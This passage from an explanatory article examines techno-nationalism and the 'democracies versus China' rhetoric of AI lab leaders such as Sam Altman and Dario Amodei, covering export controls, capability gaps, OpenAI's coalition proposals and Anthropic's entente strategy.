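# Techno-nationalism and the "democracies against China" argument among frontier AI lab leaders

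## What techno-nationalism means and who speaks this way about AI

Since about 2024, the heads of the leading American AI companies have described AI development as a contest between democracies and authoritarian states, above all China. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in January 2025 that American companies and those of allied democracies need "better models than those in China if we want to prevail". That May, Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, asked a Senate committee for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

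Amodei was describing an outcome in which democracies are ahead of China. Altman was asking for a policy, at a hearing where the rivalry with China was the reason for it. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) records that the Republican senator Ted Cruz said there that America "has to beat China in the AI race", and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said that "we want to win against China". Together, the outcome and the policy make the argument that a rival nation is close behind, so the government should do whatever keeps its own country's companies ahead. Americans were making the same argument about computer chips forty years ago, and the term "techno-nationalism" dates from then.

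### Techno-nationalism and AI nationalism

According to Park's *The Review Article on Technonationalism*, the American economist Robert Reich first used the word "technonationalism" in 1987. Fujitsu, a Japanese electronics company, wanted to buy the American chipmaker Fairchild, which supplied components for military equipment, including the communication systems that control nuclear missiles. The defense secretary, the commerce secretary and the CIA asked the White House to block the purchase, and their pressure stopped it. Officials worried about depending on Japanese chips and, Park adds, believed that Japan was overtaking the United States in technology.

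Reich criticized this way of thinking. A few years later, in *Biting Hands That Feed Us*, Reich (1991) argued that other countries' efforts to make their citizens more productive add to the world's wealth, and that Americans had no reason to regard these efforts as a threat.

Scholars then began using the word as a neutral description. Richard Samuels, who studied Japan, used it for the belief that technology is fundamental to national security, so a country must learn to make it at home, spread it through the economy and nurture the firms that produce it. Later writers broadened the term to cover almost any government support for domestic high-tech companies. Park objects that this broader usage omits the claim about security, leaving nothing to distinguish techno-nationalism from mercantilism. That objection seems right, and it suggests defining techno-nationalism as the view that a nation's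 security and standing depend on its own lead in technology, so technology policy should serve that lead.

New America's *The Rise of Techno-Nationalism* describes today's American techno-nationalism as two beliefs. One is that competition with China is zero-sum and that technological superiority will decide it. The other is that national security should outrank domestic concerns such as civil rights, competitive markets and free trade. Someone can hold the first belief and reject the second if they want America to stay ahead but oppose weakening privacy law to achieve that. New America thinks this outlook leads people to mistake widespread problems for specifically Chinese ones. When Congress questioned the head of the Chinese-owned app TikTok in 2023, members asked at length about addiction, mental health and misinformation, which are also problems on American platforms.

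The investor Ian Hogarth brought the idea to AI in June 2018 with his essay *AI Nationalism*, which predicted that continued progress in machine learning would produce "a new kind of geopolitics". Countries would see that AI could make them rich or destroy their jobs, and could change how wars are fought. Hogarth thought its effect on science might matter even more, since a country that led in AI might be the first to build a working fusion reactor. The essay lists nine possible government responses, roughly from most to least common up to that point. Paying for research is first, blocking foreign takeovers and partnerships is lower down, and nationalising AI companies is last. Hogarth expected governments to move down the list, but he said he was not endorsing this and called nationalism "a dangerous path".

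For Hogarth, then, AI nationalism was mostly something states do. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, applies the term to the claim that American companies are doing necessary work by building technology that promotes the country's culture, values and interests. Leach found this belief across six Senate hearings on AI held in 2023 and 2024. At the first, Senator Chris Coons worried that Chinese AI would reinforce the values of the Chinese Communist Party, and asked how to promote AI that strengthens "open markets, open societies, and democracy". But Leach also counts as AI nationalism a plea by Altman that new laws should spare small companies and open-source developers, which mentions no foreign country. A category that includes both remarks is too broad for studying what company leaders say about China, so a narrower term is useful.

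### Democratic-bloc rhetoric and what people confuse with it

Speakers use democratic-bloc rhetoric when they both present AI as a contest between allied democracies and authoritarian states and call for policies that favour the democracies. Altman did both in a 2024 newspaper article that called for a US-led coalition. Amodei did the same in proposing an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies gains a lead in powerful AI and uses it to bargain from strength.

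Ordinary patriotism is different because it needs no adversary. Reich wanted America to pursue its own citizens' prosperity, as Japan and South Korea pursued theirs, and did not see this as a contest. Conversely, a Canadian or Korean executive with no special love for the United States could sincerely argue that democracies should lead in AI, because that argument depends on the form of government, and any one nation matters only as one of the democracies.

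People support export controls, which are government limits on selling advanced chips abroad, for different reasons. A general might want to keep certain chips out of Chinese missiles without having any opinion about democracy. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, speaks favorably of American leadership but said in May 2025 that the controls had been a failure. He makes a techno-nationalist case against the restrictions that Amodei wants.

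Race framing describes AI development as a race already under way between nations, which one of them will win. This differs from ordinary competition, which can continue without a final winner, as it has among carmakers for a century. The AI Now Institute describes the "arms race" version as a zero-sum game whose victor gains economic, political and military dominance over every other nation. Hogarth believed that a race had begun and feared where it would lead. Cruz's remark about beating China uses race framing without mentioning democracy. Someone could also want democracies to hold a lead purely as insurance, without believing that China is racing.

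Whether China is racing to build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) is in dispute. The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh has concluded that the story of such a race "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes that judgement and adds that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to start if the story takes hold.

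Separating these claims is useful because evidence for one is seldom evidence for another. If Chinese companies are a few months behind, that helps establish how close the competition is, but it doesn't settle whether an American lead would make anyone safer or whether chip controls are the way to keep that lead.

### Compute, weights and months

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. A model consists mainly of an enormous set of numbers, called parameters or *weights*, which the company adjusts during training until the model performs well. Training takes a great deal of *compute*, or computing power, mostly from specialised chips such as those Nvidia designs. Running the finished model for customers takes more. A lab short of compute can try fewer ideas, train only smaller models and serve fewer people.

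Export controls exploit this dependence by limiting sales of advanced chips, and the machines that make them, to certain countries. The United States began with the Chinese companies ZTE and Huawei in 2018, then restricted sales of advanced chips to all of China in October 2022. Park explains that Washington can do this because American firms hold much of the intellectual property, design software and manufacturing equipment that chipmakers everywhere rely on. Washington also presses South Korea, Japan and Taiwan to cooperate.

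A model's weights are a file, so they are harder to stop at a border than chips, which customs officers can seize. Most American frontier labs keep their weights closed. Customers send requests to the company's computers, and the company can refuse a request or cut a customer off. Anyone can download, run and alter an *open-weights* model, and the developer cannot recall it. In July 2026 the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, an open-weights model with 2.8 trillion parameters. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) notes that it is by far the largest open-weights model. It is free to download, though far too big to run on an ordinary computer.

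Even when a model's weights are closed, a developer can try to copy its abilities by training another model on its outputs, a technique called *distillation*.

Caixin Global (2026) reported that Stanford University's AI Index put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent. Even a gap that looks this small is hard to interpret, because if every good model scores above 90 on a test, the last two points may represent a year of hard work. It is clearer to measure the American lead in months, by how long ago the leader could do what the follower can do today.

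The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single capability index. On that index, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

Converting index points into months requires a rate of progress. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a model seven points behind is about half a year behind. If the leaders speed up, the same seven-point gap equals fewer months. Something like this may already have happened. Since January 2026 the best open-weights models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of eight points, which would be nearly seven months at 14 points a year, yet Epoch AI puts the lag at four months. A lead can therefore get shorter in months while the difference in ability stays the same or even grows, so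 a politician can claim that the lead is shrinking or that it isn't by quoting only one of the two numbers.

The results also depend on the choice of tests. Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 tests that Moonshot itself published, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. Four months later, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might slip to as much as nine months behind, and named export controls and a crackdown on distillation among the causes. All such comparisons also leave out unreleased models, so outsiders cannot say how far apart the labs' best systems are. In late July 2026, for example, Altman was previewing an unreleased OpenAI model to the White House, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*.

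A lead of seven months matters more in AI than it would in most industries because some people expect AI systems to take over AI research. Progress would then speed up further progress, and whoever got there first would pull further ahead each month. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this view the "dominance doctrine", which holds that the first to build sufficiently advanced AI gains overwhelming power over everyone else. The paper quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote that "a lead of mere months could be decisive". It also places Amodei's sentence about prevailing near this doctrine, among the hopes that a coalition of democracies could stay ahead and then press other countries through diplomacy rather than force.

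### The speakers

Six executives account for much of the public argument. Five of them run companies that build large AI models, while Huang's company sells the chips. Altman and Amodei use democratic-bloc rhetoric in its full form. Huang and Mark Zuckerberg talk more about American leadership than about an alliance, and both favor spreading technology widely. In July 2026, all of the six except Elon Musk set out their positions within about two weeks. According to Axios, they disagreed mainly about whether safety comes from spreading powerful AI or from containing it.

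| Name | Company | Position on China |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | OpenAI | A US-led coalition should shape AI before authoritarian states do |
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic | Democracies must stay ahead, with tighter limits on chips and distillation |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Meta | The world's standard open models should be American rather than Chinese |
| Jensen Huang | Nvidia | America leads by selling its chips widely and backing open models |
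| Demis Hassabis | Google DeepMind | Countries need common safety standards, and America should start with its own testing body |
| Elon Musk | xAI | Said in 2023 that China was open to international rules on AI |

### Timeline

The entries for July 2026 draw mainly on Axios.

- **May 2023:** Altman testifies at the first of the Senate hearings on oversight of AI.
- **July 2024:** Altman's newspaper article calls for a US-led coalition on AI.
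- **October 2024:** Amodei sets out the entente strategy in the essay *Machines of Loving Grace*.
- **January 2025:** The Chinese company DeepSeek releases R1, a strong open-weights model, and Amodei publishes an essay defending export controls.
- **8 May 2025:** Altman testifies at a Senate hearing on AI competitiveness.
- **14 July 2026:** Hassabis proposes a standards body, overseen by the federal government, to test frontier models before release.
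- **16 July 2026:** Moonshot AI announces Kimi K3.
- **24 July 2026:** Huang makes the case for open models and rallies other companies behind a letter on open weights and American leadership.
- **27–28 July 2026:** Amodei calls for mandatory safety testing, Zuckerberg for broad access to "personal superintelligence", and more than 1,200 frontier-lab employees for international tools to slow AI development if necessary.
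- **27 November 2026:** The technology site Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind.

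## Sam Altman's call for a US-led coalition

On 16 May 2023, fourteen months before he called for a coalition of democracies, Altman proposed an American or global AI regulator to the Senate. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *ChatGPT CEO to Congress* (2023), the agency would license the most powerful AI systems and could revoke their licences.

Senator Dick Durbin wondered how any such body could reach developers outside the United States. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-037* records that Altman pointed to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites around the world. He admitted that the idea sounded naive, but he thought it could work because training a leading model takes chips that few companies can supply, and the US government has power over those companies. The United States could therefore set standards that other countries would need to join.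 When Senator Lindsey Graham told him that no scheme would work without doing something about China, Altman replied that a world organization wasn't strictly necessary, but that some set of controls had to have global effect, according to Digital Watch's *Oversight of AI* (2023).

Altman (2023) had already outlined his later rhetoric in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, where he wrote that companies must develop AI "with democratic values in mind" and promised to help keep America in the lead. In the same testimony, he suggested intergovernmental oversight and licences for models above some capability threshold.

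A few weeks later he spoke by video to a conference in Beijing hosted by the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit backed by China's science ministry and the city government. The Star's *OpenAI's CEO calls on China to help shape AI safety guidelines* (2023) quotes him saying "the stakes for global cooperation have never been higher". He argued that alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, is hard enough to need the best minds from everywhere, including China. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China at the time. According to ETCentric's *Altman Calls on China to Participate in Global AI Rulemaking*, the other speakers included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and staff of Huawei and iFlytek, two Chinese companies under American sanctions.

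In Beijing, Altman described rules that needed Chinese help, but in Washington he described rules that other countries would have to accept because America controlled the chips. The two speeches are compatible only if China would agree to standards the United States had already set, and Altman did not explain why it would.

### "There is no third option"

Altman gave the coalition its name in *Who will control the future of AI?*, which the Washington Post published on 25 July 2024. He describes two possible futures and writes that "there is no third option". In one, the United States and its allies build AI and spread its benefits. In the other, authoritarian governments use AI to "cement and expand their power".

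Altman argues that the United States leads in AI but could lose that lead because authoritarian governments will spend enormous sums to catch up. He cites Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever wins the AI race will rule the world, and China's aim of leading in AI by 2030. He predicts that if such governments got ahead, they would keep the medical, scientific and educational benefits to themselves, force foreign companies to hand over user data, and build new tools for spying and cyberattack. He concludes that democracies need a US-led coalition that stays ahead. The day before publication, he told Axios that the "small 'd' democratic" world had to win, and that this was an issue for the country more than for either party.

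Altman's choice between two futures merges the question of which countries build the best AI with the question of what governments do with it. An elected government can use AI for mass surveillance, and a dictator can buy AI from an American company. A year earlier, Altman had proposed a third option, an agency modelled on the IAEA, which would have rival countries as members. He keeps part of that idea near the end of the article, where he writes that setting safety norms "will require us to engage with China". Neither Axios nor *Sam Altman issues call to arms* (Ma, 2024) mentioned that line when summarising the article, so many readers saw a harsher version than the original.

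Six months after Altman made his prediction about hoarding, DeepSeek published the weights of R1. OpenAI has since described DeepSeek as state-controlled. If that is right, a lab under an authoritarian government gave away one of its best models, which is evidence against the prediction. Altman could reply that a lab that is behind gives models away to win users and would stop once it was ahead. That is plausible, but it is a guess, because no such lab has yet taken the lead, and Altman presents it as a certainty in the article.

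### What the four proposals would give, and to whom

Altman's first request is for security. Companies and the government would work together on cyberdefence and on protecting data centres, so that hackers could not steal model weights or training data. This would help OpenAI guard its most valuable property and lower the chance of criminals or hostile states obtaining a dangerous model. OpenAI's interests and the public's overlap more here than anywhere else in the article. GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* quotes the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell, who found it ironic that Altman worried about hackers stealing OpenAI's training data but not about OpenAI taking that data from the people who created it.

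On *infrastructure*, Altman wants companies to build many more data centres and power plants in partnership with the government, and he wants money to train engineers and researchers. OpenAI badly needed the computing power. At the 2023 hearing he had told senators that he would love people to use its products less, because the company didn't have enough chips. The public would get construction jobs and cheaper access to AI, but would bear some of the cost and risk of any partnership that used public money. Mitchell noted that Altman didn't mention how all that electricity use would affect the climate. Scott Bade, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, told GZERO Media that Altman was trying to make AI a "national champion", as every emerging technology industry does when it wants subsidies.

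Altman uses *commercial diplomacy* to mean clear rules on export controls, foreign investment, and which chips, data and code may be kept in data centres abroad. Companies that hope to sell worldwide benefit a good deal from knowing where they may build and whom they may serve. Citizens benefit if the rules keep dangerous capabilities away from hostile governments, but much less if the rules mainly help American companies win contracts. One policy could easily do both. Altman also wants developers in member countries to have open-source models, so that they build on American technology.

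Altman's proposal on *global norms* offers the public the most, but it commits OpenAI to the least. He mentions an IAEA for AI again, now as "just one potential model". Another model would link the AI safety institutes that Britain, Japan and other countries were setting up, and add a fund to help countries buy computing power if they followed "democratic AI protocols". The fund would probably create customers for companies like OpenAI. His last example is ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet names and addresses. These bodies would have very different powers. IAEA inspectors visit nuclear sites to check what governments declare, while ICANN does no comparable inspections.

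The four proposals do not include the licence that Altman had requested in 2023. In *CAIP Responds to Altman's AI Governance Op-Ed*, Jason Green-Lowe, who directed the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group for AI safety law, agreed with Altman about cybersecurity and export controls but called these measures insufficient on their own. GZERO Media read the op-ed as hinting that Washington should trust the industry to regulate itself.

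### China as a reason to change American law

The Trump administration asked for advice on a federal AI Action Plan in early 2025, and OpenAI replied on 13 March. Lehane (2025), writing as the company's vice president for global affairs, opened with a line about America's "global dominance" from the president's executive order. He then argued, in a single sentence, that people's freedom to use AI needs protection from both autocratic powers and "layers of laws and bureaucracy".

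Lehane lists four Chinese advantages. Beijing can quickly marshal data, energy and money, and it can press the countries in its Belt and Road programme of overseas construction to adopt Chinese AI. The other two come from AI bills in American states and copyright law in democracies.

State legislators had introduced 781 AI bills that year. OpenAI wanted the federal government to shield companies from state rules on the security of frontier models if they joined a "purely voluntary" partnership, in which federal agencies would test models and share intelligence on threats. In 2023 Altman had told Graham that an agency should be able to put a company out of business by taking its licence.

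OpenAI's reason for the change was that states can enforce their laws more easily against American companies than Chinese ones. This is true of almost every American law, including those on pollution and wages. To justify an exemption, OpenAI would need to show that a particular rule slows American AI enough to outweigh any protection it gives.

The passage on copyright attracted the most attention. American law allows some copying without permission under the doctrine of *fair use*, but whether this covers training AI models was in dispute. OpenAI argued that Chinese developers would train on copyrighted books and articles whatever the law, and that if American companies could not do so under fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over". The company also called fair use a matter of national security in the passage, which ChatGPT Is Eating the World reproduces in *OpenAI comment to White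 House Office of Science & Technology Policy* (2025).

A company that loses its fair-use defence can still pay to license the data, so this step of the argument is weak. Negotiating with millions of authors would be slow, and a Chinese rival that ignored copyright would save that time and money, but Congress could reduce this disadvantage without making the material free. In *OpenAI 11 America Action Plan*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz supports mandatory licensing like that for radio, which pays creators. He considers OpenAI's legal position defensible but is amazed that the company could make the claim about losing the race "with a straight face".

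The order of events also suggests that China gave OpenAI a better argument for an exemption it already wanted. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* points out that OpenAI and Meta were using DeepSeek to justify policies they had wanted before anyone had heard of it. In 2023, Altman had told Senator Marsha Blackburn, who was asking about country musicians, that "creators deserve control over how their creations are used". He may instead have changed his mind after seeing how good R1 was.

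### The coalition as a market

Lehane's submission also said who would be in the coalition. OpenAI wanted to keep a Biden-era system that sorted countries into three tiers, with changes that would put more of them in the top one:

| Tier | Who belongs | What they could get |
|---|---|---|
| I | Countries that commit to democratic AI principles and are unlikely to let chips leak to China | American AI with no cap on computing power |
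| II | Countries that have failed to stop chips or other American technology reaching China or its partners | American AI under stricter security, with a path to Tier I |
| III | China and a few countries aligned with it | No access to "democratic AI systems" |

OpenAI recommended looking at these tiers through a "commercial growth lens". It called the whole world except China and its few allies the total addressable market, a sales term, and asked Washington to help as many countries as possible commit to American AI. The coalition and OpenAI's market would therefore include nearly the same countries, which gives OpenAI a financial interest in a generous definition of "democratic". That doesn't make the strategy wrong. If a country's hospitals and schools run on American models, they are not running on Chinese ones, and Washington may well care about that for its own reasons.

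On 7 May 2025 OpenAI began selling the idea directly to governments through a programme called OpenAI for Countries. It would help them build data centres and offer their citizens local versions of ChatGPT, especially for health care and education. Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025) reports that partner countries would help pay for the infrastructure, as part of an expansion of Stargate, the data-centre project OpenAI had announced with Oracle and SoftBank. Axios also observed that OpenAI needed to expand abroad for its huge investments to pay off. In a document on the programme's security, OpenAI says it aims to extend its technological lead, build an international coalition for "U.S.-built democratic AI", and keep the most advanced infrastructure in America. A month later it took the same offer to Europe. OpenAI's *Ideas to Power Democratic AI* (2025) compares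 AI to the financial system that America and Europe built together, and warns of China's "autocratic version".

Altman testified to the Senate the day after the programme began, before lawmakers whom Fortune (2025) called largely friendly and deferential. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, he said that requiring developers to have their systems vetted before release would be "disastrous". Senator Cantwell then asked the four witnesses whether the country needed technical standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that writes them for many industries. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senator Cantwell Q&A* (2025) records that Altman replied, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful," and that Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, Michael Intrator of the cloud company CoreWeave and Brad Smith of Microsoft all answered yes.

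The other three witnesses also ran or represented companies competing with China. Smith told the committee that the winner would be the country whose technology the rest of the world adopted most widely, which is close to OpenAI's own view. So a person can accept everything Altman says about the race and still want federal standards. His opposition to them must rest on something else, such as a belief that they would be slow or badly written.

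### Stargate UAE and the meaning of "democratic"

Later that month OpenAI announced its first partnership under the programme, with the United Arab Emirates, a federation of seven hereditary monarchies. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* presents the project as the first Stargate site outside America, with the Emirati company G42, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank as partners. OpenAI worked on the agreement with the US government, and describes the wider programme as "rooted in democratic values, open markets, and trusted partnerships".

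The Emirates is not democratic in the ordinary sense, but OpenAI's definition of democratic AI doesn't require the host state to be. Lehane's submission bases democratic AI on a free market, the freedom of developers and users to direct AI as they see fit within safety standards, and preventing governments from using AI to control their citizens or threaten other states. The definition does not mention elections. A country can reach Tier I by committing to use AI in ways that promote its citizens' freedom. OpenAI can therefore argue that the Emirates qualifies because of how it will use the technology, regardless of who rules it.

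That answer depends on having a way to enforce it. Emiratis cannot vote out a government that turns AI against them, as voters in a democracy can. Lehane suggested an outside check, in which security rules could forbid the use of data centres for the military or intelligence missions of "human rights violators". Such a rule would help if someone other than the host and the builder decided who counts as a violator.

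The word "democratic" may instead describe the builder, as the phrase "U.S.-built democratic AI" suggests. The philosopher Émile Torres rejects this in Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, arguing that there is nothing democratic about how OpenAI and Anthropic build AI, because neither company ever asked the public whether it wanted chatbots. By that standard, hardly any private company is democratic. OpenAI has a better case if it means that American companies answer to laws made by elected governments, while the Communist Party can compel a Chinese company in secret. But that case is awkward for OpenAI because it is seeking relief from laws that elected state legislators pass. In OpenAI's defence, Lehane acknowledges that only Congress could grant the relief, so one elected body would be overruling others.

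Or "democratic" could describe the model's values. In that case, the location of the chips wouldn't matter if a copy of ChatGPT running in Abu Dhabi discussed politics as freely as one in California. Anyone could check this by asking both copies the same questions about the Emirati ruling families, censorship and political prisoners. If the answers matched, OpenAI could fairly call the model democratic, but the test wouldn't reveal whether the data centre was also using its chips to run a surveillance system.

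"Democratic AI" is best read as referring to an alliance. It means AI from an American-led supply chain, and a monarchy that works closely with Washington can belong to it. OpenAI's tiers put countries that side with China at the bottom and keep those that let chips leak in the middle, and neither criterion concerns how a country chooses its rulers. There is a respectable argument for including the Emirates on those terms. If American companies refused to work with them, the Emirates could turn to Huawei, and Washington would lose its say over how the data centre is run.

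But that is an argument for keeping a country on America's side. Altman argued in 2024 that the coalition should win because authoritarian governments would use AI to cement their own power. If the coalition had authoritarian members, it could win the race and those members could still use AI that way, running it on American chips.

Altman was still making the same pitch two years after the article. *Sam Altman renews his ‘democratic AI’ pitch* (Stan, 2026) describes the choice between democracies and authoritarians as central to his position. *OpenAI CEO'su Altman, dünyada "yapay zeka otoriterliği" oluşmasından korktuğunu söyledi* (Demir, 2026) reports that he told a podcast the same month that one of his greatest fears was "AI authoritarianism", by which he meant a group of people or a company, rather than a country, thinking it could control the world with AI. He called the vision of certain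 other companies very frightening and said OpenAI wanted to make AI cheap, powerful and available to everyone. By August, he was again warning about control by a few powerful players (TechRadar, *'The right approach is for people to deeply control the future'*).

This is a better account of the danger than the one in the 2024 article, because it covers anyone who might use AI to dominate others, in any country. It is also less convenient for OpenAI, one of the few companies that could plausibly hold such power. Altman's remedy is to spread the technology. In July OpenAI joined Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and Google in a letter urging Washington not to restrict open-source AI. Politis' *Sam Altman Reveals His Biggest Fear About Artificial Intelligence* quotes him as saying that humanity has suffered long-term harm whenever it "sacrificed its freedom for the sake of security". Axios saw him as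 trying to take both sides in that summer's dispute over whether to spread powerful AI or contain it. Anthropic was the only frontier lab that neither signed nor publicly backed the letter.

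## Dario Amodei's case for a lead held by democracies

Like Altman, Amodei thinks democracies should be ahead in AI. His coalition would keep the best chips away from China, use the resulting lead for military strength and safety work, and then bargain, whereas Altman's would sell American AI as widely as possible. Amodei has set out his plan in four essays since October 2024, and Anthropic published its own policy paper in May 2026.

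### The stick and the carrot

*Machines of Loving Grace*, from October 2024, is mostly about what could go well. Amodei predicts that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five or ten. He turns to geopolitics late in the essay. In extracts that North (2025) reproduces, he writes that AI-powered authoritarianism "seems too terrible to contemplate". He argues that democracies must therefore be able to set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world, both to protect themselves and to prevent human-rights abuses inside authoritarian countries.

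Amodei proposes an entente strategy, in which a coalition of democracies would seek "a clear advantage (even just a temporary one)" in powerful AI by securing its supply chain, scaling up quickly, and blocking or delaying adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. *The Hopium Wars*, an essay that attacks the strategy as contrary to American security, quotes his definition.

The coalition would then have military superiority as its stick and a share in AI's benefits as its carrot. It would offer that share to more and more countries if they supported its strategy to promote democracy. Amodei compares this to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology with other countries.

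Amodei hoped that democracies might turn a temporary lead into "a durable advantage". They could also use better AI to counter propaganda, as North's extracts show, and perhaps to offer people in autocracies information services that their governments could not block. He thinks there is a good chance that free information undermines authoritarian rule. In this first version, the coalition's lead is meant to weaken autocracies from within as well as deter them, which is unlikely to reassure Chinese leaders.

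### Why a cheap Chinese model did not change his mind

In January 2025, Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the release of DeepSeek's R1 made chip export controls more important. R1 had seemed to refute the case for them, because a company in a country under the controls had come close to the best American models, apparently for $6 million.

Amodei's argument begins with *scaling laws*, the finding that models improve smoothly as companies put more into training them. In his illustration, a $1 million model might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. Researchers also keep finding cheaper ways to get the same result, and he guessed that the cost of a given level of ability falls about fourfold each year as a result. He says companies spend the savings on training smarter models rather than buying fewer chips, because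 smarter models are so valuable. If he is right, an efficient method helps most when its owner has a lot of chips.

Amodei then used the same trend to argue that DeepSeek had needed no breakthrough. DeepSeek trained V3, the model underlying R1, in late 2024, and he judged it close to American models seven to ten months older, such as Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At the usual rate, a model as good as Sonnet should by then have cost three or four times less to train. V3 was also weaker than Sonnet, and he estimated, generously to DeepSeek, that this accounted for another factor of two. Together, the two factors would make a model like V3 about eight times cheaper to train than Sonnet. The $6 million also left out DeepSeek's other research. DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips, which would have cost about $1 billion, and Amodei guessed that the major American companies had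 only two or three times as many.

But Amodei expected the next stage, AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything, to take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. He thought it would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Smugglers can hide $1 billion of trade, he argued, but would struggle to hide $10 billion, let alone $100 billion. So the export controls could still keep China from getting millions of chips, even if they failed to stop DeepSeek.

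If China did get them, Amodei expected a *bipolar* world in which the United States and China each had what he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He doubted that this balance would last, because China could direct more of its talent and money to military uses. If China did not get them, he expected a *unipolar* world, at least for a while, in which only the United States and its allies had such systems. Their lead might then grow, since AI can help build better AI.

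Amodei adds in a footnote that he wants to deny China military dominance, but not AI's benefits in science and medicine. In an interview with Schneider (2025), published in *ChinaTalk* a few days later, he said that American companies could rent their models to Chinese scientists developing cancer drugs and refuse requests about hydrogen bombs or tracking nuclear submarines. Chips don't allow this selective refusal, because whoever owns them can train one model after another.

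### Spending part of the lead on safety

Schneider asked Amodei how he had come to favour export controls after warning about AI races. Amodei answered that the most dangerous position is for the United States and China to be evenly matched, because it then makes sense for both to keep going, whatever the risks. American opponents of AI laws had been saying that China would get ahead if the United States slowed down, and Amodei called this argument "absolutely correct".

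Amodei's solution is for America to have a lead large enough to give some of it up for safety. If it were two years ahead, it could spend six months making its systems safe and still be 18 months ahead. A country can widen its lead by speeding up or by slowing its rival, but speeding up leaves less time for safety. He favors export controls because they slow the rival, which avoids some of that trade-off. He also told Schneider that the plan "may be futile".

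Amodei thought two years was the largest lead anyone could achieve, even with the US government helping to protect model weights from theft.

Amodei preferred a lead held by democracies to relying on an agreement with Beijing. American companies all answer to the same law, so each knows that its competitors must also follow any rule Congress passes, but no authority governs both the United States and China. He was "relatively skeptical" of cooperation but wanted to try it, and imagined that treaties might make things 10% safer. He thought that truly compelling evidence of danger to civilization could change both governments' calculations, and he told people who want a pause that their first task should be to produce it. He expects that some form of international governance will be needed in the long run, and hopes America will negotiate it from a position of strength.

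Amodei said that he was concerned about authoritarian government anywhere, and that he would think completely differently about China if it had liberalised.

### Who might abuse powerful AI

In January 2026, as the Trump administration moved to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China, Amodei called the idea "crazy". Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026) reports that he compared it to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

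The same month, Amodei explained in *The Adolescence of Technology* why he fears these chips so much. He asked readers to imagine 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027. A government that controlled them could direct swarms of armed drones, read and interpret nearly all communications, tailor propaganda to each citizen and get superb strategic advice. Today's autocrats are limited by their need for people to carry out their orders, because people sometimes refuse, and AI could remove that limit.

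He then ranks the possible abusers, starting with the most worrying:

1. The Chinese Communist Party, because China combines strong AI, an autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state.
2. Democracies that are competitive in AI. They need these tools for defence, but so few people can operate them that a government could get around the usual safeguards.
3. Non-democratic countries with large data centres. Most cannot build frontier models, but they could seize the machines that run them.
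4. AI companies, which have the models, the expertise and daily contact with enormous numbers of users. They lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure.

The third entry applies to projects such as Stargate UAE. Amodei accepts that data centres in countries like the UAE might help democracies compete with China, but he advises caution about very large ones where the rule of law is weaker.

Putting democracies second also changes the entente strategy by requiring its members to restrain themselves. Amodei would have them use AI for defence "in all ways except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He rules out mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home, and wants great caution with fully autonomous weapons, mainly because a handful of people might command a drone army on their own. Democracies could then build an international taboo on the worst abuses, some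 of which he would treat as crimes against humanity. He also asks AI companies to commit publicly to limits on their own conduct, such as not building or stockpiling military hardware in private.

Amodei is not confident that nuclear weapons would protect a country from AI-enabled conquest, because powerful AI might find hidden submarines or disable the satellites that detect launches. A country could also fall to surveillance and propaganda without a clear moment to retaliate. Defensive AI could help, but in his view it would have to be about as powerful as the attacker's, so a country's security would still depend on who has the best systems.

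He admits that building AI carefully is in "genuine tension" with staying ahead. He doesn't think stopping is possible, because authoritarian countries would carry on even if every democratic company agreed to stop. He proposes the buffer he had described to Schneider, in which democracies would deny China chips for a few years, "spend" some of that time on safety, and put their own companies under common rules. In a footnote, he limits the buffer to a few years because China will eventually build its own chips.

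### Two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's policy paper *2028*, published on 14 May 2026, contains the most detailed version of the argument. It describes two possible futures in 2028, by which time Anthropic expects transformative AI to have arrived.

| | Democracies have a commanding lead | China is neck and neck |
|---|---|---|
| American policy | Washington tightens chip controls, pays for enforcement and disrupts distillation | Washington leaves loopholes open or loosens the controls |
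| Models | American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and the gap is growing | Chinese models are only a few months behind |
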